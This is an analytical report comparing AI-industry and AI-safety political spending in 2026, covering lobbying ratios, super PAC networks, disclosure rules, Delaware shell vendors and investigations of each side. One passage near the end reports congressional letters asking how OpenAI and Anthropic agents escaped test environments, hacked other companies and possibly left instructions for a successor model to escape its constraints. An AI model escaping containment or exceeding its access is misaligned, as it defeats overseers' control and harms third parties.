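Both networks spent most of their money before the general election campaign began. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that they put $50.7 million into primaries, about four-fifths of what they eventually spent. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Primaries are a sensible target for a group that doesn't care which party wins, because in a district that one party dominates, the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress.

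Sledge offers another explanation, that AI had become unpopular enough to make the industry's open support a liability. The campaign finance experts he interviewed pointed to public anger about data centres and lost jobs. This could explain why Leading the Future didn't spend more. According to Stan, it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left.

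Its largest expenditure in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Citation Needed puts the total at $5.2 million. Building the Future, which began running ads only in mid-October, spent all of its money on this race. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

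The network's success rate elsewhere depends on which spending is counted. PaidForPolitics calculated that the lighter-regulation side spent $6.8 million on general-election races with a declared winner, and that 69% of this money backed the winner. That calculation omits Building the Future, whose $2.5 million for Graham would reduce the share to about half. On Public First's side, 77% of the money backed winners, but the total was only $1.1 million because that side had spent so much on the primaries.

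Safe seats inflate win rates, as White shows with Fairshake, which boasted of backing winners in 86 of its 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money went to candidates who lost. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats, so a high win rate would be weak evidence that it can change results.

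In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) connects the industry's poor results to voters' opposition to data centres. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, which supports this explanation. But Democrats also won control of Congress, and a national swing against Republicans would have defeated some of these candidates whatever their views on AI. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", although Republicans it had backed were among the losers.

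## How large is the gap when both sides are counted the same way?

In 2025 technology companies spent about 10 or 12 times as much as safety groups on registered lobbying about AI. In the 2026 congressional elections, the network that wants lighter regulation spent about 1.4 times as much as its rival. For policy research, advocacy and staff, known spending by safety donors is several times that of industry, but companies don't have to disclose much of what they give.

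The table gives amounts in millions of dollars. Each ratio puts industry first, so "1 to 4" means the safety side spent four times as much.

| What each side's figure covers | Industry | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | | |
| Technology lobbying on all issues; one safety group's lobbying | 109 | 0.31 | 350 to 1 |
| Seven AI companies' lobbying on all issues; all safety groups' lobbying | 78 | 2 | 39 to 1 |
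| The same, with only the estimated AI share of the companies' lobbying | 19–24 | 2 | 10–12 to 1 |
| Policy research, advocacy and staff (industry's figure is incomplete) | 10–38 | 140–185 | 1 to 4–18 |
| Lobbying, research, advocacy and staff together | 29–116 | 140–185 | 1 to 1.2–6 |
| Technology lobbying on all issues; Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants | 109 | 400 | 1 to 4 |
| **2026 elections** | | | |
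| Super PAC spending on candidates for Congress | 38.5 | 26.8 | 1.4 to 1 |
| The same, plus Meta's commitment to its own super PACs | 103.5 | 26.8 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Money raised by the two networks, with Anthropic as safety | 125 | 100 | 1.3 to 1 |
| The same, with Anthropic left out | 125 | 60 | 2.1 to 1 |
| The same, with Anthropic as industry | 165 | 60 | 2.8 to 1 |
| **All policy and election money, 2026 forecast** | | | |
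| OpenAI Foundation as safety | 300 | 680 | 1 to 2.3 |
| OpenAI Foundation left out | 300 | 595 | 1 to 2.0 |
| OpenAI Foundation as industry | 390 | 595 | 1 to 1.5 |

### Why the extremes mislead

The ratio of 350 to one comes from dividing the $109 million in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) by the $310,000 that the CAIS Action Fund spent on lobbying. Appeals to safety donors have used much the same comparison. It counts the technology companies' lobbying on every issue, including taxes and trade, but the lobbying of only one safety group. The ratio also depends on which companies are counted. Issue One put eight companies' lobbying at $71 million for the same year, which would give 229 to one.

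The CAIS Action Fund probably isn't the biggest lobbying spender among the safety groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 for one quarter of 2024. At that rate, it would have spent $920,000 in 2025, and using that figure instead of the CAIS Action Fund's would cut the ratio from 350 to about 120.

The opposite extreme puts the safety side ahead by about four to one. It compares the same $109 million with an outside estimate of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants. Those grants include $157 million for technical research, which may eventually influence policy but isn't meant to persuade legislators. A comparison that includes this research should also include the AI companies' spending on their own safety research, which no lobbying total covers.

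### Lobbying against lobbying

A fairer ratio would include all the safety groups' lobbying. The estimate of $2 million a year was partly a guess, but the groups' filings suggest it is about right. The Center for AI Policy reported $77,591 for the first quarter of 2025, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1, and $74,165 for the second, after which it closed. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* shows $90,000 across three filings, or about $120,000 a year if each covered a quarter. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* shows a total of about $450,000 through March 2026, and $150,000 seems a reasonable guess for one year. Adding the CAIS Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation brings the total for five groups to about $1.7 million. ControlAI, PauseAI US and the AI Policy Network would add to that.

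The safety groups lobby almost entirely on AI, so it makes sense to compare their $2 million with only the companies' AI lobbying. If AI accounted for an eighth of the lobbying spending at the four largest companies and all of it at Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies outspent the safety groups by about 10 to one. If AI's share at the four largest was a fifth, the ratio is 12 to one. Counting all the companies' lobbying, whatever the subject, gives 39 to one.

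These figures leave out state campaigns on both sides. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that Encode commissioned a poll in Utah that found support for an AI safety bill, then cited the result in mass text messages urging voters to press their representatives. Such campaigns can cost more than a lobbyist, and federal reports don't cover them.

### Research, advocacy and staff

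The two sides' funding of think tanks can't be compared exactly. Coefficient Giving publishes exact sums, including about $26 million for three policy institutes in the first half of 2025, but companies' gifts to similar institutions usually appear only as ranges in the recipients' donor lists.

Safety donors spent $140 million to $185 million in 2025 on a broader category that includes advocacy groups and policy staff. The known industry spending is $10 million for Build American AI's campaign and, on a generous count, the $28 million that American Edge spent on all its issues. Industry would need to have spent at least another $102 million to match even the low end of the safety range. Gifts to think tanks and universities could conceivably be that large, but the public records don't establish it. The safety figure is also too broad, because it includes work such as methods for testing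 AI models.

Adding lobbying to both sides makes the result much less certain. On the broadest count of industry's known spending, the safety side is ahead by only 1.2 to one, and another $24 million from industry would close the gap. Industry may well have spent that much on think tanks alone. It has also given money in ways with no obvious counterpart among safety donors. Campaign Legal Center reports that AI companies joined the rush to give millions to President Trump's inauguration, and Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) suggests that gifts such as those for his White House ballroom may achieve more than ordinary lobbying.

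The reply that industry outspends safety philanthropy is correct about lobbying but doubtful about AI policy spending as a whole. The difference matters because the charge of capture was first made about fellows and think tanks, where safety donors spend most.

### Elections

Election spending allows the most reliable comparison, because super PACs must report what they spend for and against each candidate. Leading the Future's network outspent Public First's by 1.4 to 1, though spending by other safety groups may have closed the gap.

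Including Meta's $65 million would raise the ratio to 3.9 to one, but that ratio would mix a commitment with actual spending. It would also count industry's money for state elections without counting any from the safety side.

The two networks' positions partly overlap. CNBC reports that both support some safeguards. Leading the Future endorsed the final version of New York's RAISE Act, after the governor had weakened its reporting requirements and penalties. At the same time, it was spending about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had wanted the stronger version. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws.

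### Where Anthropic's money belongs

Anthropic sells AI models and also pays for campaigns to regulate them. As cainhillier (2026) writes in *Capitol Hill Climbing*, AI firms now fund both sides of the regulatory debate.

How Anthropic's gifts are classified matters most for the money the two networks have raised. Leading the Future announced $125 million. Public First Action had announced $80 million before Anthropic gave it a second $20 million, which brought its total to at least $100 million, including $40 million from Anthropic. Industry leads by 1.3 to one if Anthropic's gifts count as safety money, by 2.1 to one if they are excluded, and by 2.8 to one if they count as industry money.

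The ratio for election spending changes less, because Anthropic barred the use of its gifts in elections. Only the $3.15 million that its employees gave directly to the super PACs could be counted on either side. Industry leads by 1.4 to one if that money counts as safety spending, 1.6 to one if it is left out, and 1.8 to one if it counts as industry spending.

Counting Anthropic's $3.1 million in lobbying on the safety groups' side instead of industry's would more than double the groups' $2 million and cut industry's lead from 12:1 to about 4:1.

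Campaign Legal Center treats Anthropic as part of the industry because its owners and executives profit from AI and so have a clear interest in how the government regulates it. Some of the policies Anthropic supports would help its business. In its July announcement, Anthropic calls for tighter export controls, which would hold back Chinese competitors, and for curbs on distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Safety rules can also favour Anthropic if it already does the testing they require and a competitor would have to start from scratch.

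When it made its first gift, Anthropic argued that effective regulation would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" and that transparency rules should cover only developers of the most powerful models. It also said that vast resources had gone to groups on the other side. By July it wanted independent evaluations, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block the release of dangerous models. A power to block releases could hurt Anthropic as much as anyone, since it makes some of the most capable models. Its support for such a power is some evidence of sincerity, although a company can sincerely want a rule that hurts its competitors more.

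Choosing a ratio doesn't require settling Anthropic's motives. A count of AI companies' political spending should include Anthropic as industry, whatever it wants. The scale reply, though, depends on money that opposes the safety donors' policies, so industry's total for that comparison should exclude Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action. Anthropic's lobbying is harder to classify because some of it concerns the company's own contracts and export problems, and leaving out the lobbying money is probably safest.

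Sorting individual donors by employer can also misclassify their gifts. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had given to Public First Action. Those gifts would count as industry money even though the donors gave them to oppose the industry's side.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation made no AI safety grants in 2025, so it doesn't affect that year's ratios. One outside forecast puts its 2026 giving at $250 million, about a seventh of all AI safety funding. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

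The foundation is a charity, and the model safety research it funds could be as useful as research funded by Coefficient Giving. But the foundation's wealth depends on its stake in OpenAI, so a law that made OpenAI less profitable would leave it with less to give away. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, also runs the programme.

Counting anyone with a stake in an AI company as industry would reclassify much more than the OpenAI Foundation. Because Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, it would also reclassify Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $435 million of the $554 million from safety donors in 2025. A more sensible rule would count donors as industry only if their money comes mainly from an AI company. The OpenAI Foundation's does, while Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. Even this rule may not stay clear for long. Campaign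 Legal Center notes that Anthropic is now valued at close to $1 trillion, so an early investor's stake could become worth more than the rest of their fortune.

The forecast at the end of the table uses a broad count of industry's money in 2026. It projects the seven companies' full-year lobbying spending on all issues from the first half of the year, then adds the amount Leading the Future says it has raised, Meta's $65 million and a year of American Edge's spending, for a total of about $300 million. For the safety side, it assumes that 35% of the forecast giving goes to policy, the same share as at Coefficient Giving in 2025, and adds the $60 million that Public First Action raised from donors other than Anthropic.

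The safety side outspends industry by between 1.5 and 2.3 to one, whichever side the foundation is counted on, but these ratios rest on weak assumptions. The assumed 35% share may be far too high for a foundation that concentrates on biosecurity and cybersecurity, and counting the $100 million that the industry-friendly Innovation Council Action planned to spend would narrow the gap. Some of Public First Action's unnamed donors might already be counted among the safety donors.

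### Published ratios

The Technoskeptic's ratio of 200 to one is based on about $191 million for industry, including spending by companies outside the technology industry and even copyright holders. Applying the magazine's one-fifth guess only to the four largest technology companies, and counting all lobbying by the three AI specialists, reduces that sum to $24 million. This change explains most of the difference between 200 to one and 12 to one, and counting more safety groups explains the rest.

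Bloomberg Government's total of almost $130 million is about 65 times the safety groups' $2 million, but it covers only outside firms. Applying the same rule to the safety groups would exclude the Center for AI Policy, which used only its own staff.

Counting lobbyists has the same weakness as counting whole lobbying reports. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found 3,570 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2025. The Center for AI Policy had three. Public Citizen warns that the people it counted lobby on many other issues, so a lobbyist who spent one afternoon on AI counts as much as one who worked on nothing else.

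Election coverage often gives one total for both sides. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported more than $15 million in "AI-backed spending both for and against Alex Bores". Sledge likewise added the two networks' spending together and got $21.3 million for the same race. These totals show how much AI money reached one district, but not that most of it supported Bores. In February the news site Sludge (2026) listed Anthropic's $20 million beside Meta's $65 million as money for super PACs, two months before the restriction on Anthropic's gift became public.

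CNBC's comparison is one of the better ones because it gives the same kinds of figures for both networks. By the end of June, Leading the Future had spent $24 million and Public First $20 million, a ratio of 1.2 to one. The ratio for their announced fundraising was 1.6 to one. PaidForPolitics is also careful, listing the $2.4 million that company committees such as Google's and Anthropic's gave to campaigns as a separate category instead of assigning it to a side. Its figures for the whole campaign give a ratio of 1.3 to one.

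Critics of the safety donors have also published one-sided figures, such as the Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion. That total isn't evidence that the donors outspend industry, because it has no industry figure to compare it with.

### What has changed since 2022

The share of federal lobbyists who worked on AI rose from 11% in 2022 to 26% in 2025, and their number rose from 1,332 to 3,570, according to Public Citizen. Lobbying spending by companies that specialize in AI has grown even faster. About half of the money OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent on lobbying since the start of 2024 was spent in the first nine months of 2026, according to POGO.

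Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reports that lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI work in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. Yet Bloomberg Government had previously called $37.2 million, for the last quarter of 2025, a record, so it has probably revised its figures or its method. The growth is real, but combining the old and new figures would exaggerate it.

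The safety groups started from almost nothing. The Center for AI Policy filed its first lobbying report in December 2023, and Public First didn't exist until late 2025. Their donors' policy giving has grown much more than the groups' lobbying. In fiscal 2022, American Edge alone spent $46.8 million, possibly more than all the safety donors spent on AI policy, although little of its work then concerned AI. By 2025 the donors' policy spending was at least five times American Edge's.

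Forecasts for 2026 put total AI safety giving at about three times its 2025 level, or 2.8 times without the OpenAI Foundation. These forecasts may well be too high, but even if policy giving only doubled, it would reach $280 million to $370 million. With Public First Action's $60 million, the safety side's total would be slightly higher than the $300 million counted for industry.

Industry's lead in AI lobbying was about $22 million in 2025, and safety donors could have closed it with 12% to 16% of what they already spent on policy. Closing the same gap would take about 1.5% of their forecast giving for 2026, even without the OpenAI Foundation. The lobbying gap therefore depends largely on how the donors choose to spend their money. Anyone who relies on the scale reply, that the smaller spender can't have captured AI policy, will need a different argument if safety donors become the larger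 spender.

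## Which side must disclose more, and which has been investigated more?

Under US law, technology companies have to disclose more about their political spending than safety donors do, mainly because companies put more of their money into lobbying and elections, where the reporting rules are strictest. Safety donors give mostly through grants and fellowships, which have looser disclosure rules. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants anyway, while companies publish little about theirs.

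Investigations are harder to compare. Reporters, members of Congress and OpenAI's lawyers have all examined groups connected to safety donors. Industry's political money has been examined mostly by journalists and watchdog groups. One watchdog group filed a legal complaint about Leading the Future's super PACs in May 2026, but the agency responsible has too few members to rule on it.

### What the law makes public

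Disclosure rules depend on how money reaches policymakers, regardless of the giver's motives. A safety group that employs lobbyists files the same kind of quarterly lobbying report as Meta. The table summarises the main federal rules.

| Route | What must be public | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Total for the quarter, topics, lobbyists' names | Sum spent on each topic, officials contacted, positions taken |
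| Super PACs | Donors, payees, each payment for or against a candidate | The people behind a donor that is itself a non-profit; a payee's subcontractors |
| Private foundations | Every grant, and the foundation's large donors | Advice and contacts that come with the money |
| Other charities | Income, spending, larger grants to other groups | Donors' names |
| 501(c)(4) groups | Income, spending, larger grants to other groups | Donors' names |
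| Companies' direct gifts | Nothing | Recipient, amount, purpose |
| Fellows in government | Limited records of who pays them | Which bills or rules they worked on |

In 2025, seven AI companies reported spending $78 million on lobbying. Safety groups reported roughly $2 million, just over 1% of what safety donors gave to policy. Most of the donors' money therefore falls under the looser disclosure rules for non-profits.

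Unlike tax returns, lobbying reports name the people doing the work. cainhillier looked up the three lobbyists on the $60,000 Microsoft contract from late 2024, all of whom were lawyers. One had worked for Democrats in Congress, including Senator Amy Klobuchar, another had spent eight years with the Republican leader Mitch McConnell, and the third had spent five years at the Justice Department. A reader can guess from these careers who might agree to meet them, but can't tell whom they actually met.

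Super PACs and lobbyists also have to report sooner than charities. A super PAC must report a large payment for campaign ads within a day or two, and lobbyists report within weeks of the end of each quarter. A charity that asks for an extension can file its 2025 return as late as November 2026. Anyone following a bill through Congress can therefore see most of the lobbying while the bill is pending, but may not see the charities' accounts until after the vote.

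Tax returns are most useful for tracing money that comes straight from a foundation. The Washington Examiner found that Good Ventures gave the Horizon Institute $11.8 million in 2023, on top of the $2.9 million Open Philanthropy had given to start it. Millions more came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds. Its return lists the grants but not which clients recommended them, so the original donors stay unknown. The gap is wider for 501(c)(4) groups, which since 2020 haven't had to name their donors even to the tax authorities.

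### What the rules on fellows miss

Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow, and his office later introduced the GAIN AI Act, the chip export bill that Anthropic listed in its lobbying reports. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, and Banks's office did not respond. Because Anthropic used lobbyists, it had to disclose its work on the bill. A fellow who drafted the whole bill would not have had to disclose anything comparable. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments.

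House ethics guidance bars an office from giving fellows work that benefits their outside sponsor, except by broadening the fellow's own experience. This rule is easy to apply to a company. If Nvidia paid a fellow who then drafted export rules for chips, the benefit to Nvidia would be obvious. Horizon sells nothing and takes no policy positions, but its main donor has a cause to advance. The guidance doesn't settle whether a donor "benefits" when an official adopts the donor's view of a danger.

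Federal agencies operate under firmer rules. The criminal conflict-of-interest law covers both ordinary employees and outside experts on loan to an agency, and reporters can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't apply to Congress. But the conflict law is about money. It can stop an expert from working on a contract that would enrich the expert's employer, but it does little to restrict work on a policy that the employer's donor believes would prevent a catastrophe.

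### What each side volunteers

Coefficient Giving discloses far more about its grants than the law requires of a company. Its database lists the recipient, date, amount and purpose of each published grant, often within the same year. Companies rarely disclose this much. Google, for example, names the policy groups that receive its most substantial contributions, but not how much each receives.

The database is still incomplete, and outsiders can't tell by how much. It generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures. The outsider's count of technical safety grants for 2024 was lower than Coefficient Giving's own total. If unpublished grants explain the whole gap, almost two-fifths of the total was missing. A funder that discloses voluntarily can also choose what to leave out, and it can stop whenever disclosure becomes uncomfortable.

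Publishing grants may well become uncomfortable for a funder, because it makes the funder easier to investigate. A critic can add up the published grants in an afternoon and announce a total in the hundreds of millions, which nobody can do with Google's gifts. Safety donors therefore get some of their attention because they are more open, and a rule that required the same detail from companies would remove that disadvantage.

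### The Delaware companies

A super PAC has to report who received its money and what the money bought. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* explains that a committee may not get around this by paying a shell company that passes the money on to the firms doing the work. Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) accusing Leading the Future's two party arms of doing this.

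According to the complaint, Think Big had sent 96.8% of its spending, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had sent 94.4% of its own, about $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025. Their addresses were mail centres in Nevada, and neither had a website. Summit Ridge's only other known client was a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funded. Yet American Mission reported buying almost everything from it, including television ads, text messages, consulting, website work and even banking fees.

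The sums grew quickly. The Intercept reported in October that the network had routed more than $30 million through the new companies. Bot Mutiny's summary of that article lists $17.4 million for Summit Ridge and $21.3 million for Lantern, a total of $38.7 million, which is roughly what the whole network spent on candidates. The complaint doesn't seem to have changed the network's practice. In July, two months after it was filed, a filing by Leading the Future's Republican arm still named Summit Ridge as the payee for $48,951.63 of text messages in a Wyoming race.

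Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept, but it had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. The case depends on whether the two companies are genuine vendors. Campaigns often hire firms that subcontract, and they normally don't have to list a genuine vendor's suppliers. Campaign Legal Center argues that this exception can't apply because the two companies are extensions of the super PACs and have no independent business.

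Such companies can have an ordinary administrative purpose. In ABC News' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit*, the president of one advertising firm said it owned a separate company formed to handle the accounting and paperwork of a presidential campaign. But convenience doesn't explain why two companies formed on the same day each serve one super PAC and its affiliates. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, suggested that the real vendors might not want their names in FEC reports. Firms that work for Democrats, in particular, may not want to be seen taking money from a network that also helps elect Republicans.

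The practice also occurs outside AI. Campaign Legal Center (2022) went to court over a similar complaint, which alleged that Donald Trump's 2020 committees had passed more than $750 million through two firms. In *Mystery Money*, Beckel and Ratliff (2020) investigated companies that had given to super PACs and could not identify the owners of some of them from public records. Many of the obscure companies they found were registered in Delaware, a natural place to set up such a company.

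Hiding a vendor is less serious than hiding a donor, because the public learns little about who wants to influence Congress from the name of an advertising agency. It can still matter, because a shared consultant may be the first sign that a candidate and a super PAC are illegally coordinating, and a shell company hides that they share one.

The safety side's larger disclosure gap is about donors. FEC filings collected by Koltai show that Public First Action gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC. The total, $24.3 million, is about nine-tenths of what the network spent on candidates. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its gifts for this, and the public doesn't know whose money it was. Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors, but Build American AI, another group in its network, doesn't have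 to. On the public record, industry's network has hidden some of its donors and most of its vendors.

Even fully disclosed contributions can be miscounted. Campaign Legal Center's complaint and Koltai both put contributions to Leading the Future at more than $125 million, but the super PAC's own reports support a total of only about $75 million. The complaint's donor list includes $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm. Filings often show a partnership's gift twice, once under the firm's name and once under the partners' names, so the extra $50 million is probably the same money. If Campaign Legal Center used the $125 million figure in its September total of $180 million for the AI industry, that total is too high as well.

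The FEC can't currently settle any of this. It needs four members to make decisions, and by the autumn it had only two, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026). Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the commission had gone 19 months without a quorum, the longest period in half a century, and would probably have to dismiss dozens of cases. The commission had already lacked a quorum for about a year when it received the complaint about the Delaware companies.

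### Investigations of the safety side

Politico followed its story about the Horizon fellows with several more. In December 2023 it reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Politico and the Washington Examiner both reported that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October that the think tank's analyses informed the coming order and new export controls. Matheny had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In February 2024 Politico covered the safety groups' lobbyists, and The Technoskeptic responded with its ratio of 200 to one.

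In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up a federal institute for AI safety. They objected to its plan to fund outside research without an open competition and questioned the quality of work in the field. Politico identified RAND as the intended recipient of the funding. The letter was a serious rebuke to NIST over public money, but it didn't require RAND or Open Philanthropy to hand over anything.

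David Sacks's accusations drew far more attention. He said that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture and that donors' "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. An accusation from a White House adviser can damage a group's standing with officials, but it doesn't require anyone to produce records or give the accused a formal way to respond.

The most forceful inquiry came from OpenAI, which in 2025 subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who opposed its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief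 on Musk's side and that it was fair to ask who was behind it. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for asking about Musk's money, since a party to a lawsuit is entitled to find out whether its opponent is paying supposedly independent supporters. Its demand for messages about a state bill is harder to connect with that purpose. Answering a subpoena is also expensive for a small group like Encode, whether or not it has anything to hide, and OpenAI can absorb such costs much more easily.

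Congress has since investigated many non-profits, but apparently not the main safety donors. ICNL's *Congressional Investigations*, a running list from a legal centre for non-profits, has nearly 80 entries from November 2025 to October 2026. Four concern AI, all about alleged foreign influence on American AI development and infrastructure, especially data centres. None names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview or the Future of Life Institute. None names American Edge or Build American AI either, although both are non-profits.

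The list omits a July letter from the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), in which six House members asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that campaign on AI. Their main target was the network of Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China, and they named no safety donor. But they also asked whether organisations that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. Safety groups campaign on export controls, and Jaan Tallinn, one of their largest donors, is Estonian. A foreign gift alone doesn't make the recipient a foreign agent, because the recipient must also act at the foreigner's request or direction. Even so, an official who wanted to investigate the safety groups could start from the letter's question about registration.

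Press attention continued through 2026 and focused increasingly on Anthropic. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that the company's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that Redwood Research, a non-profit that had investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents, depended on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. This is useful to know because Coefficient Giving has ties to a competitor of OpenAI, though it doesn't show that Redwood got anything wrong.

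### Investigations of industry

Several watchdogs regularly monitor industry's spending. Issue One reviews the companies' lobbying reports every quarter, Public Citizen counts their lobbyists, and Molly White tracks their election money. Bellingcat, the investigative group where Koltai works, collected the campaign ads of both super PAC networks. Sledge cites another Public Citizen analysis of what it calls "corporate supremacist" super PACs, modeled on the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake.

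Some of this work goes beyond adding up filings. Transformer traced the career of Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, through earlier groups with hidden backers, and noted that he was reportedly at the White House shortly before President Trump endorsed federal preemption. Wired found that Build American AI was paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry, and Campaign Legal Center cited that article in its complaint.

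Several investigators have examined both sides. POGO, whose Tim Stretton criticised Horizon, also publishes figures on AI companies' lobbying. The Washington Examiner has reported on Horizon, Encode and Anthropic's lobbyists. It is therefore difficult to divide the press into supporters and opponents of either side, especially because a critical story about Anthropic can count as scrutiny of industry or of the safety movement.

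Members of Congress have questioned AI companies sharply, though mostly not about money. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats signed two letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They asked OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). This scrutiny doesn't bear on the complaint that Congress ignores industry's political influence.

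The letters were also easy to refuse. ICNL (2025) distinguishes a letter from individual members, which the recipient may ignore, from a committee subpoena, which is compulsory. A letter from a committee's chair falls in between, because the chair can follow it with a subpoena. The House Democrats were in the minority and could not make any chief executive testify under oath without the Republican speaker's help. By this measure, OpenAI's subpoenas to the non-profits had more legal force than the letters.

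### How to measure the imbalance

Examples can't show which side gets more scrutiny, because each side can choose the ones that suit it. For a fair count, researchers would search a fixed set of outlets and dates for a list of organisations set in advance for each side. They would keep only stories about a group's money or influence. Two readers, working separately, would then record whether each story treats the spending as improper. They would also need rules for handling Anthropic and articles that repeat someone else's reporting.

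Such a count would still need a denominator, and the result could depend on which one is used. Suppose it found 50 critical stories about each side in 2025. Industry spent up to 12 times as much on AI lobbying, so the safety side would have received up to 12 times the scrutiny per dollar of lobbying. But safety donors spent 4 to 18 times as much on policy research, advocacy and staff as industry is known to have spent, so industry would have received 4 to 18 times the scrutiny per dollar of that money. The safety side's defenders tend to think of lobbying when they complain of unfair treatment, while its critics are usually thinking of think tanks and fellows.

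Dividing the number of stories by the number of officials each group can reach gives another answer. The Washington Examiner counted 15 Horizon fellows in congressional offices, while the large companies employ enough lobbyists to reach all 535 members. If each fellow worked in a different office, 50 stories about the fellows would be more than three per office, and 50 about the lobbyists would be about one for every 11 members. But a fellow works beside a member's staff for a year, and a lobbyist may get half an hour with them. Per hour of access, the fellows might have received less scrutiny than the lobbyists.

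The tone of the coverage is a separate matter from money and access. If there were 50 stories about each side, and 40 of those about safety donors questioned their right to spend the money at all while only 20 of those about industry did so, that would be evidence of a double standard. Open Philanthropy's defenders make a similar complaint, that Politico described corporate lobbying as ordinary business and philanthropy as sinister.

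### Why treatment might differ

Novelty probably explains part of the early coverage. IBM has employed lobbyists for decades, so reporters had little reason to cover another quarter of its lobbying, but a little-known foundation with fellows in Senate offices was news in 2023. If this is right, new industry groups should get a similar burst of attention, and Leading the Future did. Coverage of the safety donors should also have faded as they became familiar. It hasn't clearly faded, but their spending has grown so much since 2023 that there has been something new to report each year.

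Another explanation is that readers care about influence they can't see. A visitor to a Senate office knows that a Meta lobbyist works for Meta, but may never learn who pays the salary of a fellow who works there as a member of staff. The Delaware companies on the industry side support this explanation, since reporters and watchdogs pursued them for hiding the real recipients. But Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows, including the two that mention export controls, so the placements were less secret than some of the coverage suggested.

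When philanthropists say they act for humanity, journalists can also check whether they do. A story that Nvidia lobbied for its own sales exposes no hypocrisy, because nobody expects it to lobby against them. Safety philanthropy also involves public money, since donors to charities often get a tax deduction. These differences seem a good reason to ask safety donors different questions, but not to ask companies fewer, since companies also tell Congress that what they want is good for the country.

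Brendan Bordelon's reporting is evidence against the accusation of bias. He wrote Politico's first report on the fellows and also its May 2024 story about the industry lobbyists who were gaining the upper hand. In that story he named Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch as part of the campaign led by IBM and Meta. He also showed the campaign working to influence particular lawmakers, such as Representative Ted Lieu, who had once declared himself "freaked out" by advanced AI and now wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. A reporter who wanted to protect industry is unlikely to have written this. He or his editors may still have found the philanthropists stranger than the lobbyists and chosen their words accordingly.

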